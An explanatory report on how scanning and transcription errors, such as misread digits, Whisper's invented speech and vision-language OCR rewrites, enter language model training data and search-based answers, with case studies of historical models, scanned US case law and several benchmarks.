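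The wording of a test also affects a model's score. *A Language Model from 1913* reports an experiment with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely ending to a description of an everyday situation. Rewriting the questions in older prose lowered the score of GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web text, from 48.2% to 41.2%. Talkie's score barely changed, from 51.2% to 52.3%. Some of talkie's shortfall on standard tests may therefore be due to its unfamiliarity with modern English.

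### Wrong dates in archive records

Talkie should contain no information about events after 1930. But when someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Roosevelt's presidency. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Text containing this information had got past a filter that searched documents for phrases too modern for their supposed date.

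A misread letter can't explain this, because it wouldn't turn a 1920s newspaper into an account of the New Deal. The model must have been trained on later text, which may have been transcribed accurately. The team says this can happen when a catalogue gives a modern document an early date, or when an old book contains a later introduction or footnotes. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface from a 1960 edition. The team hasn't traced the Roosevelt answer to a document, so a false catalogue date is a likely but unproven cause.

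The answer also dates the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. A misread digit could have caused this, but so could a source with the wrong date or a model mixing up facts it learned imperfectly. There is no way to tell which without the document.

*A Language Model from 1913* offers better evidence about dates. Its model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913 but stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. An earlier version also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources the researchers found in their training text were a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, and a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. For a series, the main date in the Harvard records can be the year the series started rather than the year the volume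 was published, so volumes published long after 1913 passed the date filter.

In the Czechoslovak case, TypewriterLM gave the date as November 27, 1918, but the passage the researchers found gives October 18. The year probably came from that passage, but the false day did not. A wrong date in an answer is therefore weak evidence of a wrong date in the training text.

The Polish corpus, meant to end in 1918, had similar problems. Before filtering, 331 of its documents contained the string "hitler". Searching for late years was less reliable than searching for modern names, because OCR had changed some old years into modern ones, such as 1289 into 1989 in one nineteenth-century encyclopedia. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a rule that weighs late years against spelling, since later Polish print dropped certain older forms. The rule kept 249 documents that had several late dates but mostly old spelling.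 This kept good sources like the encyclopedia in the training text, but it also kept the false 1989.

### Looking for misread facts in the answers

*A Language Model from 1913* also tested whether historical models could recall real events. The researchers described events from Wikipedia's timelines and asked each model what it knew about them and when they happened. Another AI model graded the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only some correct information that wasn't in the question.

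| Model | Training text | Parameters | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (chat version) | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM (best strict score) | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 20.3% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 billion | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 0.5% |

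The scores cover only events before each model's cutoff, so the models answered different numbers of questions. The scores also don't indicate which project had the best OCR. TypewriterLM's developers kept only Harvard books with both quality scores above 92, which is better than the collection's average. TypewriterLM's lower score probably has more to do with its size and its training text, which is about a fifth as much as talkie's, than with OCR quality.

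Talkie's answers would be a good place to look for misread facts. Of its answers to 719 questions about events before its cutoff, about 135 showed some knowledge of the event and met the looser of two scoring standards but failed the strict one, often presumably because the year was wrong or missing. Someone could compare each wrong year with the OCR text of pages that mention the event, and then with the page images. None of the teams reports having done this.

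Many of the wrong years would have nothing to do with OCR. The largest model in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained on text up to 1918, dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669. Its training text covered neither event, so it gave years from before its cutoff.

These models can repeat text added during scanning. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on nineteenth-century London texts, sometimes produces the words "Digitized by Google". That notice is easy to recognize and appears in thousands of books, whereas a misread birth year may appear only once.

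Outsiders could search for such errors in talkie's answers if they had its training text. When the model came out, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing talkie* that it was free to use and hoped the team would also release the training data. The team's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm, lists the base model, the chat version and the web-trained twin, but not the larger model that Levine and colleagues hoped to release in the summer of 2026.

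They also plan to transcribe the whole corpus again with their own OCR software, partly because newer programs had inserted modern facts into old texts. The team could then train two otherwise identical models, one on the old transcripts and one on the new, and ask both about dates on which the transcripts disagree. If each model gave the date in its own transcripts, the first model's wrong answers would be clear cases of OCR errors turning into false statements.

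## Scanned court decisions, in training and in search

Court decisions are a good place to look for misread facts, because a ruling can depend on a single digit or the word "not", and lawyers treat the published text as authoritative. Much of the free, downloadable American case law comes from Harvard's Caselaw Access Project. People checked the names and dates of its cases, but not the text of the opinions. That text is now in at least one large open training set and in a free legal search engine. A language model could therefore learn a misreading in training or retrieve it when answering a question.

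### What people checked and what they didn't

Between 2013 and 2018, the Harvard Law School Library digitized its bound volumes of court decisions with Ravel Law, a startup that later became part of LexisNexis. Staff removed the bindings and scanned 38.6 million pages from 39,796 books, according to LawNext's *The Caselaw Access Project* (2024). The Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project* gives the total as more than 6.7 million cases.

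A contractor extracted the text with ABBYY FineReader, a commercial OCR program, and divided each volume into cases. The Caselaw Access Project's *What data do we have?* explains that people reviewed each case's party names, docket number, citation and date, but left the opinion as raw OCR output. The team declined reports of individual misread words, writing in *Reporting problems*, "We fully expect these errors in every case."

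People reviewed only the citation that identifies the case itself. An opinion may also cite dozens of earlier cases and statutes, and those citations are part of the unreviewed text. Harvard's entry for *Brown v. Board of Education* should therefore have the right citation for the case, but that citation may be wrong in Harvard's text of a later opinion that cites *Brown*.

Harvard's description of the data gives no error rate. The closest measurement is from Britain. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (2023) reports a word error rate of 2.8% and a character error rate of 4.2%, based on a check of three lines from each of 40 judgment pages that Tesseract had transcribed. The word rate is normally higher, so either a few words were very badly garbled or the two labels are swapped. If 2.8% of words are wrong, a 5,000-word judgment has about 140 errors. Harvard used different software on different books,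 so its rate could be well above or below 2.8%.

### Where the text went

Harvard's agreement with Ravel Law limited most readers to 500 cases a day. Those limits expired in March 2024, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project* (2024), and anyone can now download and reuse the whole collection.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) included the case law in *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of openly licensed text for training language models. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on a filtered version. Case law made up 19.4 billion tokens, or 1.94%, of the first model's training text.

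Kandpal and colleagues removed documents with pervasive OCR errors from several collections of scanned books. Their filter scores a document by how common its individual words are, so a document full of strings like "tbe" and "whicli" gets a low score. They didn't apply this filter to the case law. It would have caught few plausible errors there, since one wrong section number barely affects the score of a long opinion.

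They do write that someone corrected OCR errors in the cases after digitization. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) lists what the corrections covered: encoding, normalization, repetition, redundancy, parsing and formatting. Teraflop AI, the company that did the work, describes it similarly in *Caselaw Access Project FAISS index*. These repairs make the text easier for a program to handle, but they would not restore a misread digit. To do that, someone has to check the page or another copy of the decision.

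Another copy may be in the same training set, because the Common Pile also includes decisions taken from court websites. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 consecutive words. One misread word spoils every run that contains it. If errors are spread evenly and the word error rate is w, the share of runs that survive is:

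share of matching runs = (1 − w)²⁰

At a word error rate of 2.8%, a scanned opinion would share only about 57% of its runs with a perfect copy, so the filter would keep both, as it would at any error rate above about 0.5%. Keeping both does some good, because the model then trains on the right number as well as the wrong one. However, most older decisions have no second copy from a court website.

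### What the Free Law Project corrected

The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free search engine for court decisions. Lissner (2024) announced in *All the Case Law* that the project had added Harvard's entire collection, which it counts as nearly nine million decisions, and had made over a million "enhancements" to the data. The project's staff worked out what each citation referred to, matched court names to a verified list, and used machine learning to repair the structure of millions of cases.

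These changes mostly affect how the database organizes a decision. The Free Law Project's *How does the data in Harvard's Caselaw Access Project compare to CourtListener's* adds that the project's staff occasionally fix errors that the public reports. A reader could report a missing "not", but only after noticing it. Even if every enhancement had corrected a misread word, there would be about one correction for every nine decisions, in a collection whose creators expected errors in every case.

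Harvard's scans stop at 2018, so the Free Law Project has started scanning newer volumes itself. By April 2026 it had scanned more than 200,000 pages and hoped to reach 2.5 million by the fall (Palin, 2026, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*). The project already downloads new decisions from court websites, and it scans the books mainly to get the official page numbers that lawyers cite.

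The project will therefore have two versions of many recent decisions, one from the court and one from a scan. Software could compare them and flag every difference, including misread digits. Some differences would be revisions the court made before printing, but a person could tell these from scanning errors by checking the printed page. Palin doesn't mention any plan to do this.

### Errors that change the law as stated

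Section numbers are an obvious risk. Under section 1983 of title 42 of the United States Code, people can sue state officials who violate their rights. Section 1988 covers lawyers' fees in such cases, among other things. If OCR software reads the 3 as an 8, the result is still a real section in the same area of law, so "the plaintiff sued under section 1988" would look normal to anyone who didn't know the difference.

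Footnote markers can also change numbers. Court opinions have many footnotes, and OCR software often turns a small raised numeral into an ordinary one. "Section 12" followed by footnote marker 3 then becomes "section 123". The footnote can also end up in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page. If the footnote quotes a repealed statute or an argument the court rejected, the opinion may seem to endorse it.

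A missing word leaves even less trace. "The defendant is not liable" and "the defendant is liable" are both good English.

Automatic correction can make this problem worse. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) describes a model that transcribes handwritten Latin court rolls, and compares its output with a version corrected by Google's Gemini. In a few sample lines, the original model made ten errors, nine of which a reader could spot and fix. Gemini's version had only four, but three of them were misleading. It left out the word *totius* ("of the whole") and introduced a mistake where the manuscript was especially clear. The sample is tiny, but counting errors would have favored the version that was more likely to mislead. The researchers advise against using the corrected version without the original beside it.

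Software that misreads a page's layout can also attribute words to the wrong person. Printed reports often begin each case with headnotes, short summaries written by an editor or publisher. Headnotes are not part of the decision, as the US Supreme Court said in 1906 in *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* If software merges a headnote into the opinion, the editor's paraphrase looks like the court's own words. Merging a dissent into the majority opinion is worse, because the losing argument then looks like the ruling.

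Copyright has reduced the risk from headnotes in newer volumes. Harvard had headnotes removed from cases still under copyright, using boxes that people drew on the scans, as the Free Law Project's *Why are there redactions in the case law scans?* explains. For its own scans, the Free Law Project uses a machine-learning tool called Blackletter to cover editorial material before OCR. Harvard did not redact headnotes in older, public-domain volumes, so the software still has to distinguish the editor's words from the judge's in those volumes.

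### One digit in "347 U.S. 483"

The citation for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in public schools, is 347 U.S. 483. This means that the case starts on page 483 of volume 347 of the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions. The effect of a misread digit depends on which digit it is:

| Misread citation | What it points to |
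|---|---|
| 847 U.S. 483 | Nothing, because the series has only just passed 600 volumes |
| 347 U.S. 488 | A page in the middle of *Brown* |
| 348 U.S. 483 | *Williamson v. Lee Optical*, a 1955 case about opticians |

A program can reject the first, and the second still takes a reader to the right case. The third is dangerous because it leads to *Lee Optical*, a real Supreme Court decision that supports a very different argument. Both cases involve the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but *Brown* struck down a form of discrimination. In *Lee Optical*, the Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription, and lawyers cite the case to argue that courts should defer to legislatures.

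Errors are easier to detect in citations than in birth years, because citations usually repeat some of their information. The full form includes the case name and year, so software with a list of cases could detect that the volume number in "*Brown v. Board of Education*, 348 U.S. 483 (1954)" doesn't match the case. The software has less information to check when an opinion gives only "348 U.S. 483".

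The error would also affect legal research done without a language model. The Free Law Project's *Bulk Legal Data* includes a table showing which opinions cite which, and lawyers use such links to see how later courts have treated a case. If software relied on the misread number, *Brown* would lose a link and *Lee Optical* would gain a false one.

A model is unlikely to learn the wrong citation for *Brown*, since thousands of other opinions cite it correctly. It would be more likely to learn a wrong citation for an obscure state decision that only two or three later opinions cite.

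### Citations that a model invents

Language models also produce false citations that don't come from scanning errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for an airline passenger relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up, and a federal judge in New York fined them and their firm $5,000. A citation has a strict format, so a model that hasn't memorized the right one can fill each position with something likely. *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, by Lissner, introduced the Free Law Project's tool for catching made-up citations. The tool can show that a citation is wrong, but not how the model produced it.

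There seems to be no published case in which anyone has traced a model's legal error to a bad scan.

Making that connection would require searching the training text for the wrong citation together with the name of the case. Finding the number alone would prove little, because almost any plausible volume and page will appear somewhere among millions of opinions. One of the invented cases in *Mata* had a citation that fell inside a real decision on another subject. If the training text pairs the right name with the same wrong number, and the printed page has the correct number, the scan is a credible source of the error. If the pairing appears nowhere in the training text, the model probably made the citation up.

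The model's answers are weaker evidence of where an error came from. A model that has learned a misreading should repeat it when the question is reworded, while an invented citation often changes between attempts. A misreading also tends to replace one or two characters with similar-looking ones and leave the case name and ruling intact. But a model can get a digit wrong when recalling a citation that was correct in its training data.

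As with talkie, training two otherwise identical models, one on the raw text and one on the corrected text, would give a firmer answer. Comma would be a practical place to start because Kandpal and colleagues released both the models and the training text. A later section describes how to trace an answer back to its scan.

### When the model reads the bad text itself

Many legal AI tools use retrieval, which can give a model a misreading it did not learn in training. A single bad copy is enough, even if thousands of correct ones exist.

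OCR errors can also stop a search from finding the right document. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier results. Chiron and colleagues found in 2017 that OCR errors caused searches to miss 7% of relevant documents, and de Oliveira and colleagues found in 2023 that search results start to get worse at a word error rate of about 5%. If court decisions are closer to the 2.8% measured in Britain, a search will usually find them, and the model will get mostly correct text.

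### MultiOCR-QA: the same passage with and without errors

Piryani and colleagues built a test called MultiOCR-QA to measure how OCR errors affect a model's answers after a search has retrieved the text. It has 50,079 question-answer pairs based on historical documents in English, French and German. Each passage comes as both raw OCR text and a corrected transcript. A language model wrote the questions and answers from the corrected version. The researchers then asked six other models the questions, giving them one version or the other.

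The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5 72B, a large Chinese model from 2024. An answer counts as right if it contains the expected words.

| Language | Questions | Average character error rate | Right with corrected text | Right with raw OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 875 | 12.5% | 63.7% | 50.2% |
| French | 10,004 | 5.2% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| German | 39,200 | 28.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |

The other models' scores fell by similar proportions, and larger models did not consistently handle errors better. The German scores were low even with corrected text, probably because the expected answers were longer and models had to reproduce them exactly.

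Exact matching also overstates the damage. A model that copied the misspelling "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor) from a German passage could be marked wrong, although a reader would understand the answer. When answers were scored on similarity of meaning, no model lost more than 10% of its score in any language.

Some of the lost points do come from false statements. In one English passage, a man said the sense of his leg was gone. The OCR software had turned "sense" into "fence", a common error in old books because the long form of the letter s looks like an f. When asked what had happened to the leg, Google's Gemma-2 27B answered that "the fence of his leg is gone". A reader would notice this absurd answer, but if the model repeated a misread section number in the same way, the answer would look fine.

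The researchers also prompted Gemma to correct the passages before answering, using 500 questions per language. In English, the share of answers that matched exactly rose from 9.0% to 12.2%, but the share that contained the expected words fell from 45.6% to 42.8%. The latter share also fell in French, from 41.4% to 29.6%, and in German, from 5.6% to 3.4%. Gemma may have modernized old spellings, which would break the match without changing the meaning, or replaced words that were already right. Correcting the answer instead of the passage was usually even worse, because the model no longer had the original wording by then.

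### OHRBench: errors in the whole search system

MultiOCR-QA gives each model the right passage. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also tests the search step of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,561 page images from seven fields, including law, and 8,498 questions. It excludes questions that a model could answer from memory.

The score, called F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one and penalizes both missing and extra words. The systems averaged 36.1 out of 100 with human-checked transcripts. They averaged 31.1, about 14% lower, with transcripts from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 2025 vision-language model that was the best OCR software tested. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score remained even with the checked transcripts, so better transcription alone would not have made these systems reliable.

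Part of that 14% came from charts, which are rare in court opinions. On questions about ordinary text, the best OCR software lowered the score from 45.0 to 41.4, a drop of 8%. Reading order is a bigger concern for law because court opinions have so many footnotes. On questions that required joining separated paragraphs, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored only 8.8, compared with 17.8 for MinerU, a system that analyzes the layout in a separate step. Checked transcripts scored only 18.7, so these questions were hard even without OCR errors.

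In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues damaged the page images with effects such as watermarks and thickened letters, then ran OCR on them. When the damage altered the evidence for more than 60% of the questions, the scores of most search methods and models fell by nearly half. Changes to formatting alone did much less harm, even when they affected a similar share of questions.

Neither benchmark counts confident falsehoods. A refusal, a garbled name and a wrong date can all lower the score in the same way. About a third of OHRBench's answers are numbers, so someone could make a more useful count by checking how often a wrong number in a model's answer matches a wrong number in the OCR text.

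The models that answered the questions in both benchmarks date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at working out what a garbled word should be. But they have much less evidence of an error when a passage reads "section 1988" instead of "section 1983" and nothing around it suggests the correct number. A more capable model may even be more likely to repeat the error because it follows the text more faithfully.

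Errors in a search database are easier to fix than errors in a trained model. If someone corrects an opinion on CourtListener, any system that searches the current version can use the right text immediately, but Comma will keep whatever it learned from the copy that Kandpal and colleagues collected in 2024. A database can also label doubtful transcripts or show the scanned page next to the answer.

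Another option is to skip the transcript and search the page images directly. *Lost in OCR Translation* (2025) compares this approach with ordinary text search. A model that receives the page image works from the printed digit, although it can still misread it.

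## Transcribers that invent text: Whisper and vision-language OCR

The newest transcription software can write text that isn't on the page or in the recording. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer, once added a killing to its transcript of a story about an umbrella. Vision-language models (VLMs) have added names when transcribing lists from the archive of a military dictatorship. Newer systems usually make fewer mistakes than the software they replace, but their mistakes are often fluent and so harder to notice.

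### How expectation fills a gap

Whisper and VLMs write a transcript one token at a time. Each choice depends on the signal, meaning the sound or the image, and on the text so far, which suggests what usually comes next. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how the two combine:

p(text | signal) ∝ p(signal | text) × p(text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a piece of text fits the signal, and the second measures how common such text is.

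Suppose a page contains the surname Marton, and "Martin" is 100 times as common in the model's training text. On a clean page, the letter shapes might favor Marton by 10,000 to 1, which makes Marton 100 times as likely as Martin overall. If a smudge means the shapes favor Marton by only 5 to 1, Martin is 20 times as likely. If the smudge hides the name completely, the shapes favor neither and Martin is 100 times as likely, but the output is still a normal surname, as it is in the other two cases.

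Real systems don't calculate the two factors separately, so the expected wording can override even clear print. Older OCR programs also use word lists to identify unclear letters, but they rely much less on the surrounding sentence.

Silence is the extreme case because the audio contains no words. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, points out that Whisper has no way to represent silence in text. To handle silence correctly, it has to stop generating text, which is what it does worst.

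### The umbrella story

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) reports the first large outside test of text invented by Whisper. The test used 13,140 short recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech from people with aphasia and a comparison group. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In April and May 2023, Whisper invented a passage for 1.4% of the recordings. The researchers judged nearly 40% of the invented passages harmful or concerning, for example because they added violence or false claims about a person.

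In one of Koenecke's examples, the speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a rambling passage that included the words "so he killed a number of people".

To find invented text, the researchers ran each recording through Whisper twice. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they then reviewed by hand the recordings whose transcripts differed. This method would miss any sentence that Whisper invented both times, so the true rate for that version was probably above 1.4%.

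The Freelance's *Don't Whisper it* reports 312 transcripts with invented text, presumably across both runs. That would be about 1.2% of 26,280 transcripts, which may be why later papers quote the result as "roughly 1%".

Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer. This fits the mechanism, since longer pauses leave more silence in the recording. An average error rate can therefore hide a higher rate among people whose speech is hardest to transcribe.

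These results are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI has since improved the model, as the AI Incident Database notes.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Later tests have focused on recordings without speech, where any transcribed words must be invented. Barański and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper this way in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the newer large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such inputs.

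Zolkepli's figures for the same version, from September 2026, are higher:

| Recording | Clips | Whisper wrote words | Whisper wrote anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence with faint room noise | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds without speech | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

The last column counts even a lone full stop, which does little harm. The silence figure is based on only 26 of 42 clips. Zolkepli also turned off a feature that makes Whisper retry a suspicious passage with different settings, so an ordinary user might see less invented text.

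On 4,421 real recordings without speech, all three OpenAI versions that Zolkepli tested wrote words every time. A rate near 100% is unsurprising, though, because Zolkepli had collected those recordings because a model had already failed on them. The failure rates from the search for such clips are more informative. Large-v3 either wrote words where there was no speech or repeated itself at length on 54.7% of 8,000 clips from AudioSet, a collection of noisy YouTube sound. The share was 2.9% for recorded meetings and 0.01% for carefully selected read speech.

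The 0.01% helps explain how Whisper can transcribe speech very accurately and still often invent text. Most speech recognition tests use clips already trimmed to the speech, which removes the silence and music that cause the inventions. On one standard set of English audiobook recordings, large-v3 got only 3.5% of words wrong.

Some recognizers newer than Whisper also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several of them on noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%.

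### "Thank you for watching"

Much of what Whisper writes over silence comes from a small stock of phrases. Common ones include "Thank you for watching" in English, its equivalent in Malay, and "to be continued" in Russian. Others credit the volunteers of Amara.org, a subtitling site. On the 4,421 recordings without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in Zolkepli's list of known invented phrases.

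These phrases resemble the captions at the end of online videos, where Whisper probably learned them. OpenAI trained the original model on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) explains that nobody checked all that audio by hand, so the training data may have paired silence or music with unrelated text. If a video ends with music while a caption thanks the viewer, the transcript contains words that nobody spoke. After enough such examples, the model learns to output a caption for closing music.

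Whisper's insertion of "thanks for watching" into transcripts is one of the clearest cases in which noise in training transcripts seems to reappear as confident output. This link is an inference because OpenAI has not released the training data, but the phrase would be hard to explain otherwise.

This case differs from a misread birth year because Whisper is transcribing rather than answering a question about the world. The false caption also appeared in nearly the same form in a great many videos, whereas a misread date may occur in one book.

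A list of stock phrases can help remove invented text, but people do sometimes thank their viewers, so a filter that deletes such thanks everywhere will also delete real speech. Zolkepli found that the list works well only when another program has already established that nobody is speaking.

### Invented text in training transcripts

Developers also use Whisper's transcripts to train other speech recognizers, including Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper, and Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3. The developers filter the transcripts first, and Nvidia's process includes a step for removing invented text.

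Zolkepli argues that this filtering cleans the data but doesn't teach the new model to stop inventing text. The filter deletes the clips on which Whisper wrote a caption over music, so the new model never sees those clips paired with the correct output, an empty transcript.

The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli tested none of those four models, and there is some evidence against it. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) mentions an earlier finding that Distil-Whisper invents less text than the original Whisper on long recordings. Nvidia also applied the obvious remedy by including recordings without speech in Canary's training data.

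That remedy can make a model leave out real speech if the developer overdoes it. Mesolitica, a Malaysian company, included recordings without speech when it trained its own versions of Whisper. One version wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But when a synthetic voice spoke one of the stock phrases, that version recovered the phrase only 41.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

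Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on both silence with an empty transcript and synthetic recordings of the stock phrases with the correct words. In the best version, the rate of writing words over silence fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and recovery of spoken phrases rose to 82.7%. That version still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech. Its average character error rate (CER) across 58 languages also rose, from 30.5% to 39.8%, so the training made transcription worse in at least some languages.

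*Calm-Whisper* reports over 80% less invented text on non-speech audio, with no loss of accuracy on speech. A developer would still want to check other languages before relying on it, because one of Mesolitica's models matched large-v3 on English audiobooks but failed on almost every other language in Zolkepli's test.

### Medical notes and court transcripts

Fortune (2024) reported that hospitals already use tools built on Whisper, and quoted a Hugging Face engineer who said call centers and voice assistants use it too. Medical conversations contain many pauses. A doctor who reads the note a week later may not remember whether the patient mentioned a drug, and nobody can check the note if the clinic has deleted the recording.

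Courts face a similar risk. Koenecke warned of serious consequences if such transcripts were used in trials. There seems to be no published case of text invented by Whisper entering a court's official record, but here too, someone would have to compare the transcript with the audio to find one, and people use transcripts largely to avoid listening to the audio.

### Near-empty pages

A blank page in an old book, or one with only a chapter title, is a visual equivalent of silence in a recording, and a VLM may fill it with text.

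*FineBooks*, by Majstorovic and van Strien, describes a test, published in August 2026, of 14 open OCR models. FineBooks is a joint project of Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI. The test uses 2,165 pages from six natural-history books in English, French, German and Latin. Experts had transcribed the pages years earlier for a European digitization program. The best model, dots.mocr, read the pages with 97.6% accuracy, and several others came close.

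FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* scores near-empty pages separately because models differ most there. It warns that a model can transcribe full pages well and still produce "runaway hallucination" on sparse ones. An overall score can hide this because it pools all the characters:

pooled CER = errors on all pages / correct characters on all pages

If a model makes 40 errors on each of 99 pages of 2,000 characters, its character error rate (CER) is 2.0%. If it then copies a 20-character title page correctly but adds 1,000 invented characters, that page has a CER of 5,000%, but the pooled rate rises only to 2.5%. In a training set, the invented text would look like another paragraph from the book.

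The 97.6% score also doesn't count some modernized letters as errors. Eighteenth-century printers used the long s and joined some letters together, and many models silently replace these with modern letters. FineBooks scores each page twice, once with the old forms and once with some of them converted, and the 97.6% comes from the second method. Modern letters are fine for someone who only wants to know what a book says, but a scholar of old printing would need the originals. Majstorovic and van Strien conclude that the models are not yet good enough for scholarly transcription.

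Differences between the top models may be due to chance, since all the pages come from six books. The test also leaves out newspapers, handwriting and Fraktur, the blackletter type common in older German and Finnish print.

Scores are lower on a broader test. In *CHURRO* (2025), Semnani, Zhang and colleagues combined 155 historical collections and trained a small VLM on them. The model scored 82.3% on print and 70.1% on handwriting, where 100% is a perfect match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 80.9% and 63.6%. These averages cover many languages and scripts, including some with only a handful of training pages.

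### Names added to an archive

Government agencies under Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973 to 1985) left a large archive on microfilm. Historians and human rights investigators use the records to establish what happened to people, so a wrong name can do serious harm.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 OCR systems on 175 pages that the country's human rights institution had approved for release. Some of the results were:

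| System | Type | CER, median page | CER, mean | Word error rate (WER), mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | general VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 15.12% |
| Surya-OCR | VLM for OCR | 4.00% | 8.87% | 19.13% |
| DocTR | traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 31.43% |
| Tesseract | traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% | 41.21% |

Qwen was far ahead on a typical page. Its mean CER is much higher than its median because it failed badly on a few pages, sometimes by skipping or repeating text. DocTR, a traditional system, had a slightly lower mean CER than Qwen in reasoning mode, although Gardella and colleagues write that VLMs consistently beat the traditional systems.

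They also read the transcripts and looked for text that the image didn't support. They had told the models not to invent anything and to write "[ilegible]" wherever the page was unreadable. On one region with no readable text, most of the VLMs they show wrote plausible words anyway. Different models wrote different words, which is good evidence that the words came from expectation rather than from a faint trace on the film.

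Bad film doesn't explain all the errors. In lists of names, some models added people who weren't on the page, even where the print was clear. Elsewhere they replaced one person or country with another, usually in passages that a human could read easily. In these cases, the models substituted probable text for legible text.

Such errors barely affect the score. Changing "Uruguay" to "Paraguay" takes three edits, which adds 0.15 percentage points to the CER of a 2,000-character page. Three obvious one-character typos in ordinary words would add the same amount without misleading anyone.

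Gardella and colleagues give examples of each type of error but don't count them, so we can't tell from their results whether a VLM corrupts one name in fifty or one in five thousand.

### TrOCR and Qwen on eighteenth-century print

Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) give better numbers in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*. They compared TrOCR, a model built for OCR, with an older and smaller version of Qwen, a general VLM. Both models were trained further on about 195,000 lines, most of them from eighteenth-century books, and then tested on about 10,000 lines from other books.

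Qwen had a character error rate of 0.60% and a word error rate of 2.48%, compared with 1.05% and 3.89% for TrOCR. Both results are excellent for print of that age. Qwen also handled poor black-and-white scans better.

The two models tended to fail differently. TrOCR stayed closer to the shapes on the page, but once it lost its place, the errors could spread along the line. Qwen's errors were usually short, and some changed the meaning:

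| Printed text | Qwen's transcript |
|---|---|
| rigorously enforced | merely enforced |
| tarded not the execution | seemed not the execution |
| Groans of the Britains | Gentleman of the Britains |

The first example nearly reverses the sense of the passage. In the second, "tarded" is presumably the end of "retarded", which the printer had split between two lines. The models received one line at a time, so Qwen had only half the word. It might have transcribed the word correctly if given the whole page. The third example removes a reference to the "Groans of the Britons", a fifth-century appeal to Rome for help.

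Qwen also modernized some spellings, such as "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ".

The study offers only weak evidence that Qwen makes more plausible errors and TrOCR more garbled ones. Both models often produced real words when they made a mistake, and Vesalainen and colleagues say that the overall proportions don't clearly separate them. In one line, TrOCR changed "inequality" to "incapable", which no spelling checker would catch. The evidence that Qwen tends to rewrite text more than TrOCR does comes mainly from reading examples.

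Lee, Mohta and colleagues provide firmer evidence for this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a controlled experiment in which they misspelled words in 1,706 documents and asked models to transcribe the pages. In one version they replaced letters with similar-looking ones, so that "standard" became "stsnbard". On scientific papers with these changes, the word score of a large Qwen model fell by 12.4 points, compared with 0.2 for Tesseract. When the large Qwen model failed to copy an altered word, it wrote the correctly spelled original 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a much smaller Qwen model.

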